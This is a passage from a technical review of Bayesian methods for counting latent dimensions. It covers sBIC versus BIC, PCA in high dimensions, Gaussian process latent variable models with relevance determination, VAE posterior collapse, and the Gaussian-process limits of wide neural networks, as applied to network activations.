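For a model with k components, let Fₖⱼ be its best-fit likelihood multiplied by n^(−λ), with λ computed as if the true number were j. There is one such value for each j from 0 to k. The score Lₖ is their weighted average, and the weight on each j is that smaller model's own score, Lⱼ:

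Lₖ × (L₀ + … + Lₖ) = Fₖ₀L₀ + … + FₖₖLₖ

The equations can be solved in order because L₀ is known from the start. The equation for k = 1 is then a quadratic in one unknown, L₁, with a single positive solution. Once L₁ is known, we can solve for L₂ in the same way, and so on up to the largest model. BIC is equivalent to using only Fₖₖ, the smallest of the values in the average, so a model's sBIC score is never below its BIC score.

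Drton and colleagues compared sBIC and BIC on simulated data with 20 coordinates and 500 observations. Each true component had a total variance of 2 and each remaining direction a variance of 1, which they describe as a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. With nine true components, sBIC found the correct number in 75.6 per cent of 2,000 runs and BIC in 0.3 per cent.

A rough calculation explains such a large difference. The correct model should improve the log-likelihood by about 298 nats over a model with no components, and fitting the random variation in the sample adds about 72 more, for a total of about 370. BIC's penalty for the nine components is 447 nats, so BIC ranks the model with no components above the correct one. The penalty is only 280 nats when calculated from the learning coefficient for nine components when none is real.

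The smaller penalty does not always help. With up to five true components, sBIC was almost always right, but with fifteen or more, both criteria could fail, usually by selecting too few. In a second set of simulations, the variances of the true components rose in equal steps from 2. With nine true components, sBIC was correct in 6 per cent of runs with 50 observations and 99 per cent with 250, compared with 0 and 69 per cent for BIC. But on pure noise with 30 observations, sBIC selected at least one component in about a fifth of runs, while BIC almost never did. Someone more worried about selecting spurious dimensions than about missing real ones might still prefer BIC for a sample that small.

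The choice of criterion can matter a great deal in real data. Drton and colleagues compared probabilistic PCA and factor analysis models on the scores of 24 men in the ten events of the 2008 Olympic decathlon. BIC chose one principal component, and sBIC chose factor analysis with four factors. For 21 wines rated on 14 qualities, BIC chose four principal components and sBIC chose eight. Nobody knows the right answer in either case. Drton and colleagues consider a single component too few for the decathlon, because several of the later eigenvalues still account for a sizeable share of the variance. Samples of 24 and 21 are much smaller than those for which sBIC was reliable in the simulations.

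### When the prior never fades

The learning coefficient is the same for every prior that meets the conditions above, but an individual method can still depend heavily on its prior. Drton and colleagues tested a competing method, normal-gamma, which gives the weights a normal prior and the noise variance a gamma prior. They ran it on the same kind of data with two different priors. They set one using the true covariance matrix and the true number of components, which no user would know, and the other as if the number of components were the largest possible.

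The first version chose the correct number of components in every run with 20 coordinates, nine true components of steadily rising variance, and 4,000 observations. The second version never did, and was off by about nine components on average. BIC and sBIC were correct in essentially every run at this sample size.

More data did not fix the second version because the normal-gamma method multiplies together the probabilities that the prior alone gives to each observation, instead of updating its predictions after each one. The prior's influence therefore never fades. This failure is a reason to distrust the approximation, but it does not show that the exact evidence is equally sensitive to the prior. The exact evidence also depends on the prior's width, as the previous section showed, but for a fixed number of coordinates this effect stays bounded while the penalty grows with log n.

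### Many coordinates and few observations

All these approximations assume that n is large compared with p. In *Automatic PCA Dimension Selection for High Dimensional Data and Small Sample Sizes*, Hoyle (2008) studied data that violate this assumption, such as genetic data with 10,000 variables measured on 100 people.

When 100 observations of 400 coordinates contain only noise of variance 1, every true eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 1. The sample covariance matrix has only 99 non-zero eigenvalues, which range from about 1 to 9. The largest therefore overstates the true variance in its direction about ninefold. The Marčenko–Pastur law gives the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues as v(1 + √(p/n))², where v is the noise variance, p the number of coordinates and n the number of observations.

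A real component is visible only if it produces a sample eigenvalue above this edge. Its strength is its variance in excess of the noise, divided by the noise variance. For large p and n, the component is visible only if its strength exceeds √(p/n), which is 2 in the example. Below this limit, the leading eigenvector of the sample carries no information about the true direction, and the eigenvalues look the same as if the component did not exist, so no correct Bayesian method can count it. Above the limit, the component is visible but the sample overstates its variance, so a true variance of 5 appears as about 10.

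Hoyle calculated that Minka's formula includes a component only if it is at least about 1.8 to 2 times as strong as the detection limit, for n from nine-tenths down to one-tenth of p. In the example, the required strength is about 3.85 instead of 2. The formula expands around the single best set of directions and uses the inflated sample eigenvalues as its estimates. In a space with far more dimensions than observations, a huge number of other directions explain the data nearly as well, and together they contribute much of the integral.

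Hoyle rewrote the integral in terms of the overlaps between the model's directions and the sample's eigenvectors, then integrated out all but a few variables. The new approximation stayed accurate up to much larger p in his simulations. In the limit of large p and n, it counts exactly the eigenvalues beyond the noise edge. A conventional significance test on the largest eigenvalues gives the same answer in that limit, so the disagreement between Bayesian and classical tests described in the previous section disappears here. In small samples, the significance test was somewhat more accurate.

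Drton and colleagues derived the corresponding thresholds for BIC and sBIC when the number of coordinates p grows in proportion to the sample size n, with p/n approaching a constant c below one. If the weakest component's strength exceeds c log n, the probability that BIC finds the correct number of components approaches one. For sBIC, the threshold is (c/2) log n. Below its threshold, each criterion's probability of finding the correct number goes to zero.

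With 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 observations, c is 0.41. The formulas give thresholds of 3.8 for BIC and 1.9 for sBIC, but they omit smaller terms that still matter at this size. Using the exact gain in log-likelihood, the thresholds are about 5.2 and 2.8. The detection limit is only 0.64, so a component of strength 2 would be clearly distinguishable from noise in the eigenvalues, yet both criteria would leave it out. Increasing p and n in proportion would widen the gap, because both thresholds grow with log n while the detection limit stays the same.

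AIC, which applies a constant penalty per parameter, can detect weaker components in this setting, but it lacks a Bayesian justification and, when p is fixed, does not converge to the right number as the sample grows. The learning coefficients used in sBIC are also calculated with p fixed. Drton and colleagues list the evidence of singular models in high dimensions as an open problem, so sBIC is not proven to approximate the evidence when the sample is only two or three times as large as the number of coordinates.

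These thresholds also assume that the number of true components stays fixed as the number of coordinates grows. If the number of components grew in proportion to the sample size, the noise eigenvalues would no longer follow the Marčenko–Pastur law, and Hoyle expected that it would then be difficult to prove any method correct. A wide layer whose activations vary in hundreds of real directions may well be closer to that case than to the one the theory covers.

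## How does selection work when the latent variables act nonlinearly?

If one latent variable moves the activations along a curve that winds through 50 perpendicular directions, probabilistic PCA may need 50 components to describe the curve because it is a linear model. A nonlinear model could describe it with one latent variable if it can also learn the curve's shape. The best-developed Bayesian method replaces the weight matrix H with an unknown smooth function and averages over its possible shapes.

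### A prior over functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. To specify one, we need a mean, usually zero, and a covariance for every pair of inputs. The formula that gives these covariances is the kernel. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

K(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / ℓⱼ²)

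Here s² is the variance of the function's values and ℓⱼ is the length-scale of input j. The function's values at two points have a correlation of 0.61 if the points are one length-scale apart, and 0.01 if they are three length-scales apart. The function therefore changes quickly along an input with a short length-scale and hardly at all along one with a very long length-scale.

Giving each input its own length-scale is the Gaussian process version of automatic relevance determination (ARD). We choose the length-scales by maximising the evidence, which has an exact formula when the noise is Gaussian. For n observations y with kernel matrix K and noise variance v:

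log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + vI) − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures fit and the second penalises flexibility. Suppose two observations have inputs that differ by one unit, along input j only, with a function variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The two function values are almost identical if the length-scale is much longer than one unit, and independent if it is much shorter. When both observations equal 1, the long length-scale makes them 3.7 times as probable as the short one does. When they are 1 and −1, the short length-scale makes them about 3,700 times as probable as the long one does. One such mismatch outweighs six matching pairs, but if every pair matches, the evidence for a long length-scale keeps growing with each new pair.

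*Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) fitted a Gaussian process to 120 observations that depended on only one of two inputs. The fitted length-scale was about 1.7 for the relevant input and about 140 for the irrelevant one, so the fitted function was almost flat along the irrelevant input.

### Why the original model cannot choose its dimensions

The Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM), which Neil Lawrence introduced in 2004, treats the inputs as unknown, unlike ordinary regression. The input for each data vector is its position in a latent space, and each coordinate of the vector is a separate function of that position. All these functions have the same Gaussian process prior.

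Probabilistic PCA averages over the latent variables and optimises the weights. Lawrence's GPLVM instead optimises the latent variables and averages over the functions that map them to the data. Because it optimises a latent position for every data point, each extra latent dimension adds 10,000 parameters for 10,000 activation vectors, with no Occam factor to offset the better fit.

Adding a prior on the positions doesn't help if we still optimise them, because the kernel depends only on distances relative to the length-scales. Dividing all positions and length-scales by ten leaves the kernel unchanged but moves the positions closer to the peak of the prior, so optimisation can avoid nearly all of the prior's penalty.

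Titsias and Lawrence (2010), in *Bayesian Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model*, measured the resulting overfitting on video frames of a face. They trained the model on 1,000 frames, hid half the pixels in 965 others and tested how well it could fill them in. The average error was 10.6 with two latent dimensions and 9.7 with five, but 19.7 with ten or thirty. Their new version, which averages over the positions too, had an error of 7.4 with thirty dimensions.

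### Averaging over the positions

Titsias and Lawrence give every latent coordinate a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The evidence is then an integral over all possible positions X of the data Y:

p(Y) = ∫ p(Y | X) p(X) dX

This integral has no exact solution, because the positions appear inside the inverse of the kernel matrix. Titsias and Lawrence therefore approximate the posterior over positions by a simpler distribution q, in which each coordinate of each position has its own Gaussian with mean μ and variance S. Any such q gives a lower bound on the log evidence:

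log p(Y) ≥ average of log p(Y | X) under q − KL(q, prior)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far one distribution is from another. For one coordinate of one position it equals ½(μ² + S − 1 − log S). If the data fix a coordinate to within a tenth of the prior's width, S is 0.01 and the average divergence is 2.3 nats. This is the same tenfold Occam factor as in the example of the unknown mean, but here it applies to every data vector. With 1,000 data vectors, a latent dimension known this precisely has to improve the fit by about 2,300 nats.

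The average in the bound is still intractable, so the second step introduces inducing variables, which are the function's values at a small number of chosen points in the latent space. The approximation predicts the rest of the function from these values and subtracts a penalty for the variance they leave unexplained. It also assumes that the inducing variables and the positions are independent under the approximate posterior. The calculation then needs only averages of the kernel over each position's Gaussian. For an inducing point with coordinate z, each latent dimension multiplies the average kernel by

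exp(−½ α(μ − z)² / (αS + 1)) / √(αS + 1)

where α is the dimension's ARD weight, 1/ℓ². If α is zero, this factor is 1 for every position, so the dimension has no effect on the data. Its positions then matter only through the KL term, which falls to zero when μ = 0 and S = 1. A dimension that has switched off costs nothing, and its posterior equals its prior.

Titsias and Lawrence maximise the bound over the Gaussians, the inducing points, the noise and the ARD weights together. They tested the method on 1,000 sets of 12 measurements from oil flowing through a pipe in one of three patterns. They started with ten latent dimensions, and the fit switched off seven, leaving three. In a plot of the two dimensions with the largest weights, three of the 1,000 points had a nearest neighbour from a different flow pattern, compared with 26 for the older GPLVM with two dimensions. The fit didn't use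 the flow-pattern labels, so this is good evidence that it recovered real structure, although nobody knows whether three is the correct number of dimensions.

### What the count depends on

The kernel determines which shapes a single latent variable can produce. In *Preventing Model Collapse in Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) generated 500 observations, each with 100 coordinates, from points on a two-dimensional S shape. In one of two data sets, the true functions combined smooth and periodic variation. The Bayesian GPLVM with its usual squared-exponential kernel recovered the S less well than a model with a more flexible kernel. If the kernel can't produce the true function, an extra latent dimension may compensate, as extra components did in linear models.

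The shape of the latent space also affects the count. The standard prior spreads positions over an unbounded line, plane or higher-dimensional space. A closed ring must be cut to fit on a line, which puts neighbouring points at opposite ends, so a smooth model would probably use two dimensions for a ring. The invented network of the first section has six directions of variance and three local dimensions. A GPLVM could place its slower circle in a plane, describe the faster one as a function of the slower, and use two more dimensions for the colour disc, giving a count of four rather than six or three.

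Initialisation can also change the count, because the evidence may have several peaks. Cai warns that two people who fit the same model from different starting points may select different inputs, and recommends several restarts. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the Bayesian GPLVM found the S only sometimes, even with the best of six settings for the number of inducing points. They suspect that optimising these points makes the fit unstable.

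Even a perfect optimiser would maximise only a lower bound on the evidence. Suppose the bound is 10 nats below the evidence for two dimensions and 50 nats below it for three. If the evidence is 30 nats higher for three dimensions than for two, the bound is still 10 nats higher for two. A fixed number of inducing points covers a higher-dimensional space more thinly, so the error probably leads to selecting too few dimensions.

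We must still decide when an ARD weight counts as zero. On the oil data, seven weights went to zero, but on the face data, with thirty dimensions available, many weights were small but nonzero. A cut-off is hard to justify because a small weight, which corresponds to a long length-scale, can mean either that the dimension is irrelevant or that the function is nearly linear in it. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (2015) shows that ARD gives inputs with a nearly linear effect much less importance than equally relevant inputs with a nonlinear effect.

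The ARD weight can be a misleading measure of how much a latent dimension affects the data. With s = 1 and ℓ = 1, the weight is 1, and moving through the latent space changes a data coordinate with an average variance of 0.42. With s = 10 and ℓ = 10, the weight falls to 0.01, but the variance rises to 0.99. According to *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017), data determine the ratio of ℓ to s much better than they determine either number alone.

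In regression, one can calibrate the cut-off by adding an artificial input known to be irrelevant. This is harder in a GPLVM because fitting the model also estimates the inputs, so an added input could end up explaining some of the data.

### Switches in place of thresholds

Dai, Hensman and Lawrence (2015), in *Spike and Slab Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, replaced the cut-off with a probability. They multiplied each latent dimension by a switch that is either 0 or 1, with equal prior probability. This is called a spike-and-slab prior because it combines a spike of probability at exactly zero with a broad distribution over other values. Fitting the model estimates the posterior probability that each switch is on, and the data points' positions along that dimension if it is.

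One experiment mixed two known signals into 12 coordinates and fitted a model with five latent dimensions. The switches for two dimensions had probabilities close to 1 and the other three had probabilities close to 0, which matches the number of signals. The length-scales separated the same two dimensions from the rest, so the switches weren't necessary in this test.

A harder test used two data sets that shared one signal and had one private signal each. The model recovered all three signals and assigned them correctly, but it also switched on a fourth dimension for both data sets, which contained what the paper calls structured noise. The switches showed clearly which dimensions the model used, but the count was four instead of three.

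On 3,000 images of the handwritten digits 1, 7 and 9, the model kept ten of twenty dimensions. Dai, Hensman and Lawrence classified new images by their nearest neighbour and got the best accuracy with the six dimensions that had the shortest length-scales, but the length-scales showed no clear gap after the sixth. Like many of Minka's 120 dimensions for face images, the other four presumably help to predict pixels but not to do the task, which here was to identify the digit.

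### Neural networks as the nonlinear map

A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network, the decoder, which turns latent variables into data. A second network, the encoder, computes an approximate posterior over the latent variables for each data vector. Training maximises a lower bound of the same form as before, with one KL term per latent variable for each data vector. It usually optimises the decoder's weights instead of averaging over them, so the bound has no Occam factor to penalise a needlessly complicated decoder.

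Even a plain VAE switches off some latent variables, because unused ones cost nothing. Karaletsos and Rätsch (2015), in *Automatic Relevance Determination For Deep Generative Models*, added ARD by multiplying each latent variable by a relevance weight, whose prior variance the fit can shrink to zero. They trained both versions on 1,600 images from the face data that Titsias and Lawrence had used:

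| Hidden units in the network | Latent variables offered | Kept by the plain VAE | Kept with ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 21 | 9 |
| 200 | 100 | 16 | 8 |
| 400 | 50 | 27 | 9 |
| 400 | 100 | 26 | 9 |

The version with ARD also gave new images a higher probability in all four settings, so it did not lose useful information by keeping fewer variables. Its count barely changed with the size of the network or the number of variables available, as one would want from a property of the data. But a variant of ARD with a simplified calculation kept between 11 and 21 variables, of which only about nine had weights clearly above zero. Karaletsos and Rätsch thought this variant had not finished training, and acknowledged that the consistent count of nine might be a local optimum.

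### Pruned correctly or lost in training

Posterior collapse occurs when a latent variable's posterior equals its prior. ARD should do this to an unneeded dimension, but it can also happen to a dimension needed to model the data. Many researchers blamed the KL term, because it directly penalizes any difference between the posterior and the prior, and tried to weaken it during training.

In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation on a VAE with a linear decoder, which is equivalent to probabilistic PCA. They proved that the lower bound (the ELBO) has no local maxima beyond those of the exact log-likelihood, so approximating the posterior doesn't cause the collapse in this case.

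Fixing the noise variance too high can cause collapse even when the likelihood is exact. In the three-coordinate layer with eigenvalues 6, 3.8 and 0.2, a noise variance fixed at 4 leaves only one component, and one fixed at 7 leaves none, because the model attributes all the variation to noise. Lucas and colleagues found that the collapsed solutions are no longer local maxima if training also estimates the noise variance. Li and colleagues also found that more latent dimensions vanished as they raised a fixed noise variance in a nonlinear GPLVM trained on handwritten digits, and that learning the variance prevented this.

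Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects*, accept that collapse is desirable for dimensions the data do not need, but argue that training a nonlinear VAE can also get stuck in a bad local optimum. They added a slight nonlinearity to a linear decoder, which sets small outputs to zero and moves larger ones slightly towards zero. However slight this nonlinearity is, there are data sets for which the best solution reconstructs every data vector perfectly, but every latent variable is collapsed at another local optimum. Learning the noise variance does not remove this local optimum. In their experiments, deeper networks reconstructed the data less well even without a KL term. When reconstruction is poor, the estimated noise stays high, which leads to further collapse.

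Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, trace collapse to the model and the data instead. They prove that a posterior collapses exactly when the probability of the data does not depend on the latent variable. The proof takes the fitted parameters as given, so it doesn't explain how training arrived at them. The theorem also holds at the bad optimum that Dai, Wang and Wipf describe, where the decoder ignores the latent variables, so failed optimisation could still be a cause of collapse.

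Wang and colleagues also give an example that poses a bigger problem for counting. Their data come from two well-separated clusters, and the model has a latent variable for cluster membership and a very flexible decoder. In one best-fitting solution, the latent variable identifies the two clusters. In another, the decoder describes both clusters by itself, so each value of the latent variable produces the whole data set. The two solutions have the same likelihood, even though only the first uses the latent variable.

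Restarting the fit can expose a bad local optimum, since another run should reach a higher bound, but it can't distinguish between two solutions with the same likelihood. Counting active latent variables therefore requires a learned noise variance, several restarts and a decoder that is not flexible enough to describe the data without the latent variables. A Gaussian process prior helps limit the decoder's flexibility, because the evidence penalises unnecessarily complicated functions.

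### Recordings from real neurons

Like researchers studying a network's activations, neuroscientists record many units at once and want to know how few variables explain them. Jensen, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold GPLVMs for discovering non-Euclidean latent structure in neural data*, applied a GPLVM to neurons that encode a fruit fly's heading. They allowed the latent space to be a ring, which avoids the cut described above. With one latent variable, the ring predicted held-out activity better than a line and had higher estimated evidence.

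However, when they added a second latent variable on a line, it followed the overall level of activity, so heading alone had not captured all the structure in the recording. In a separate test on artificial data from a ring, they fitted a model with two circular variables, each with its own length-scale, and the fit switched one off.

A later method from the same group counts dimensions in much larger recordings. *Scalable Bayesian GPFA with automatic relevance determination and discrete noise models* (Jensen, Kao and colleagues, 2021) uses Gaussian processes to make the latent variables change smoothly over time, while each neuron's underlying activity depends on them linearly. On artificial data with three latent variables, the likelihood of older methods kept rising as the number of fitted dimensions increased to ten, but the lower bound of the Bayesian version peaked at three. With ARD,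 a single fit that started with ten dimensions also kept three.

They then analysed 30 minutes of recordings from a monkey reaching for targets. The recordings covered 130 neurons in the motor cortex and 70 in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position. Starting from 25 latent variables, the fit kept 16 for the motor neurons and 12 for the somatosensory ones. A joint fit to both areas kept 19. Two separate sets would require 28, which suggests that the areas share some variables.

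The inferred variables also predicted the speed of the monkey's hand better than smoothed recordings did, and one slow variable had a correlation of 0.40 with reaction time. These results are correlational, so they don't establish that the brain uses those variables to control movement.

The joint count also depended on timing. Motor neurons predicted movements 100 to 150 milliseconds ahead, while somatosensory neurons mostly reflected the current movement. Shifting the motor recordings by 100 milliseconds to align the two areas improved the bound and reduced the number of dimensions, although the neurons and their activity were the same. A linear map from latent variables to neurons cannot easily describe a delay, so it needs extra dimensions when the same signal appears in the two areas at different times.

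## Where do Gaussian process assumptions fail for deep networks?

A GPLVM can describe a network's activations badly even if the network is wide enough to behave like a Gaussian process, because the two Gaussian processes describe different things. In a GPLVM, the unknown function maps hypothetical latent variables to activation vectors, and its probability distribution expresses uncertainty about one trained network. In the theory of wide networks, the function maps actual inputs, such as images, to outputs, and it is random because the weights are random.

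### From random weights to a Gaussian process

Radford Neal found the connection in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer, and Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deep ones. Take a network with N hidden units and one output:

z(x) = b + Σ wⱼ φ(hⱼ(x))

Each hⱼ is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a bias. The nonlinearity φ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the weights and biases are independent random variables with mean zero, and each output weight has variance W/N so that the sum does not grow with the number of units. The output is then a bias plus N independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the sum of these terms becomes Gaussian as N grows. The outputs for any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so the random function becomes a Gaussian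 process.

The same argument works for each further layer, with the units of the layer below in place of the inputs. The kernel of a layer gives the covariance between one unit's values for two inputs, x and x′:

K₀(x, x′) = B + W (x · x′)/d

Kₗ(x, x′) = B + W × average of φ(u)φ(v)

Here B is the variance of the biases and d is the number of input coordinates. The average is over Gaussian u and v, whose variances and covariance come from the kernel of the layer below.

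For a ReLU network with B = 0 and W = 2, the variance stays the same from layer to layer and only the correlation changes. A correlation of ρ in one layer becomes [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π in the next. Two inputs at right angles start with a correlation of 0, which rises to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 in the next three layers, regardless of the network's task.

Lee and colleagues' induction widens the layers one after another. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved a version in which all the layers widen together, in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*.

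### Why the labels leave the hidden kernel unchanged

The recursion uses the inputs, the nonlinearity and two variances, but no labels. In the infinite-width limit, learning from labels does not change the hidden kernel afterwards either. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2021) shows why. The log prior probability of a hidden kernel grows in proportion to the width, but the log-likelihood of the labels stays the same size. In a wide enough network, any departure from the recursion therefore lowers the log prior by more than it can raise the log-likelihood.

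Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lecture notes* that only the output weights still learn in this limit. The network then does Bayesian linear regression on the features that its random lower layers produce.

This leaves no learned capabilities for the proposed method to count. For a given set of inputs, the kernel matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the second-moment matrix of the activations, up to a constant factor. Probabilistic PCA relies almost entirely on these eigenvalues. If two infinitely wide networks with the same architecture were trained on the same photographs, one to recognise animals and the other to count them, their hidden layers would have identical kernels. Any method based on those kernels would return the same number for both, and that number would reflect the photographs and the architecture, not what each network learned.

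The same theory suggests fitting a GPLVM to an untrained copy of the network as a control. In a wide untrained network, each unit is an independent draw from the same Gaussian process, just as a GPLVM assumes for each coordinate, so the GPLVM should recover roughly the number of ways in which the inputs vary. We can learn something about training from the trained network's count only if it differs from the untrained copy's count.

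### Finite width in a linear network

Gaussian processes often predicted better than trained networks on the digits and photographs that Lee and colleagues tested. But Aitchison (2019) points out in *Why bigger is not always better* that infinite Bayesian networks perform much worse than the best finite ones, and suggests that the infinite networks' fixed kernel is the reason.

He illustrates the difference with a linear network, which is easy to analyse. It has four inputs, H hidden units and ten outputs. Given the first-layer weights V, the outputs are Gaussian with kernel XVVᵀXᵀ/H plus noise, where the rows of X are the input vectors. The first layer can therefore change the shape of the kernel. As H grows, VVᵀ/H approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, so the kernel becomes a multiple of XXᵀ and the network reduces to ordinary linear regression.

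Aitchison generated outputs for 20 inputs from networks with one, two or four hidden units, and estimated the evidence for many widths H by averaging over 64,000 random draws of V. Each time, the evidence was highest at the true width. Bayesian counting therefore worked inside a neural network, but the data came from one of the candidate models. In two further tests, he altered the inputs of the generating network so that no candidate was correct. The evidence still peaked at a finite width, but that width was only the most useful approximation.

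A small calculation shows how width and labels compete. Take a linear network with one hidden layer of N units and Y outputs, with many more units than training examples. Follow a single direction in the space of examples, scaled so that the input kernel has eigenvalue 1 there. Let the kernel of the labels have eigenvalue t in this direction and the hidden layer have eigenvalue g. Without output noise, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues' formulas give a log posterior, up to a constant, of:

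−(N/2)(g − log g) − (Y/2)(t/g + log g)

The first term is largest at g = 1 and the second at g = t. Setting the derivative to zero gives Ng² − (N − Y)g − Yt = 0. For t = 16, the solutions are:

| Hidden units per output | Hidden eigenvalue g |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| Infinitely many | 1 |

With few units per output, the hidden layer resembles the labels. With many, it resembles the inputs.

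If a deeper linear network has equally many units in every hidden layer and in the output, each layer covers an equal share of the distance, measured by ratios. With L hidden layers, input kernel G₀ and label kernel G_out, the kernel of layer l is:

Gₗ = G₀(G₀⁻¹G_out)^(l/(L+1))

Suppose that three directions have equal variance at the input, and that the labels have eigenvalues 16, 1 and 1/16 in them. With three hidden layers:

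| Layer | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 |
| Hidden 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Hidden 2 | 4, 1, 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Hidden 3 | 8, 1, 0.125 | 1.3 |
| Labels | 16, 1, 0.0625 | 1.1 |

In the usual infinite-width limit, every hidden layer would keep the eigenvalues 1, 1, 1. Here training changes them, so there is something to measure, but the rank is still three at every layer. Whether a Bayesian method would count one, two or three directions depends on the noise level below which a direction no longer improves the predictions.

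Aitchison calculated that the prior variance of the kernel in a linear network is proportional to the number of layers divided by the width. By this measure, the kernel of a 16-layer network with 1,024 units per layer is about as flexible as that of a one-layer network with 64 units.

### Infinite networks that learn features

The kernel stays fixed because of how the weights are scaled as the network grows, and it can change under other scalings. Suppose the output is the sum of vⱼφⱼ over N hidden units, divided by √N, with each vⱼ of size about 1. In a network with 10,000 units, moving every φⱼ by 0.01 in the direction of vⱼ's sign changes the output by about 1. As the width grows, the movement each unit needs to produce that change approaches zero. If we divide by N instead of √N, each unit has to move by about 1 to produce the same change, however wide the network is.

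Yang and Hu (2020) proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that, for a broad family of scalings, gradient descent in the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both, provided that the limit is stable and training changes the network. The standard scaling leads to a fixed kernel because its learning rate has to shrink as the width grows. Their alternative, the maximal update parametrisation, lets every layer change as much as possible without making the activations diverge.

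In a test on Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words around it, the vectors for American cities and states looked random in the fixed-kernel limit. In the feature-learning limit, cities and states formed separate groups, and finite networks came closer to this result as they grew wider. Infinitely wide networks can therefore learn representations, although the theorem covers only training times that do not increase with width.

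Yang, Robeyns and colleagues reached a similar result for Bayesian models by letting the number of outputs grow along with the width. Real data have a fixed number of outputs, so they copy the labels N times, which makes the log-likelihood N times as large. The posterior then settles on the kernels that maximise:

log p(labels | G_L) − Σ νₗ KL(N(0, Gₗ), N(0, K(Gₗ₋₁)))

Each KL term measures how far a layer's kernel Gₗ departs from the one the recursion would give, and νₗ is the layer's relative width. A model trained this way, called a deep kernel machine, learns each layer's kernel directly, without individual units.

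The kernels closely matched those of finite deep Gaussian processes, in which a Gaussian process replaces the weights of each layer. The match was usually good at widths of about 128 or more. On a data set on building energy use, the deep kernel machine had an average prediction error of 0.47, compared with 0.83 for a similar model whose kernels followed the fixed recursion.

In a deep kernel machine, each layer's representation is a single matrix, which would make its dimensions convenient to count. But the machine's objective is unsuitable as evidence because it counts each label N times, which overstates how much the data support the more complex model.

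### Does training reshape the kernel or only rescale it?

Most current theories of finite Bayesian networks start from the Gaussian process limit and add finite width back. Helias and colleagues distinguish approaches in which training can only rescale the kernel from those in which the kernel's shape can adapt to the labels. This difference matters for counting because rescaling the kernel multiplies every eigenvalue by the same number, which leaves the participation ratio unchanged.

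The first approach predicts test error well. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully connected network with L hidden layers and one output by multiplying the infinite-width kernel by L numbers, one per layer. The paper compares this theory's predictions with networks of up to about ten layers, sampled from the Bayesian posterior given up to about 1,000 training examples. On handwritten digits, with 200 units per layer and a smooth nonlinearity, the theory explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in test error. It was less accurate when the network was deep and the training set was large.

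The geometry of the hidden activations may change. Baglioni and colleagues distinguish the effective kernel, which predicts outputs averaged over many possible networks, from the kernel of the actual activations in one network. The two coincide only in the infinite-width limit. A GPLVM is fitted to the activations, so even a perfect theory of the effective kernel might not predict how many dimensions the GPLVM would find.

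The effective kernel can even change shape in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. For these networks, Baglioni and colleagues replace the single numbers with matrices that weight pairs of positions differently. For networks with several outputs, they need a matrix that relates the outputs to each other.

Training may also add features suddenly. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cites work on grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy, where the kernels acquired entirely new features after the transition. A count made before such a transition may not hold afterward.

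### A trained image classifier

Aitchison trained a 34-layer convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten classes and compared its kernels with those of the corresponding infinite network, which is a Gaussian process. Before training, the two networks' kernels were highly correlated at every layer. After training, the correlation was about 0.5 at the first layer and fell almost to zero at the last, where the trained network's kernel resembled that of the class labels.

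In the infinite network, the eigenvalues followed a power law at every layer, with the i-th eigenvalue roughly proportional to 1/i. In the middle layers of the trained network they were more even, which Aitchison interprets as a way to keep as much information about the image as possible. At the last layer, about nine eigenvalues were large and roughly equal, and the rest were much smaller.

Nine is the expected number for ten classes, because ten equally spaced points span nine directions. A linear count at this layer would be precise and easy to interpret, but it would recover the number of labels minus one, and few people would say that the network has nine capabilities. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) derives a related limit in a simplified model of training, where the features that correlate directly with a label of c components span at most c directions.

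### Neighbouring tokens are not independent samples

A GPLVM assumes that each activation vector is drawn independently. But a language model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it, and tokens from the same text share a subject and style. As a result, 10,000 tokens from 20 articles contain far less information than 10,000 tokens each from a different article.

Treating dependent vectors as independent inflates the count of latent dimensions. For example, in a sample of 100 independent noise vectors with 20 coordinates, each with variance 1, the largest sample eigenvalue will be about 2 by chance. Adding a component for it improves the log-likelihood by about 17 nats, less than BIC's penalty of 46, so BIC correctly rejects it. If every vector appears ten times, the gain rises tenfold to 167 nats but the penalty rises only to 69, so BIC wrongly accepts the component.

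The effect should be weaker for real tokens, because they are not exact copies. Taking one token from each text removes most of the effect but leaves a smaller sample. The dependence between tokens can also be modeled, as Jensen and colleagues did for neurons by making the latent variables change smoothly over time. This helps if the dependence comes from the latent variables, but not if it comes from the noise.

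### Coordinates share more than the latent variables

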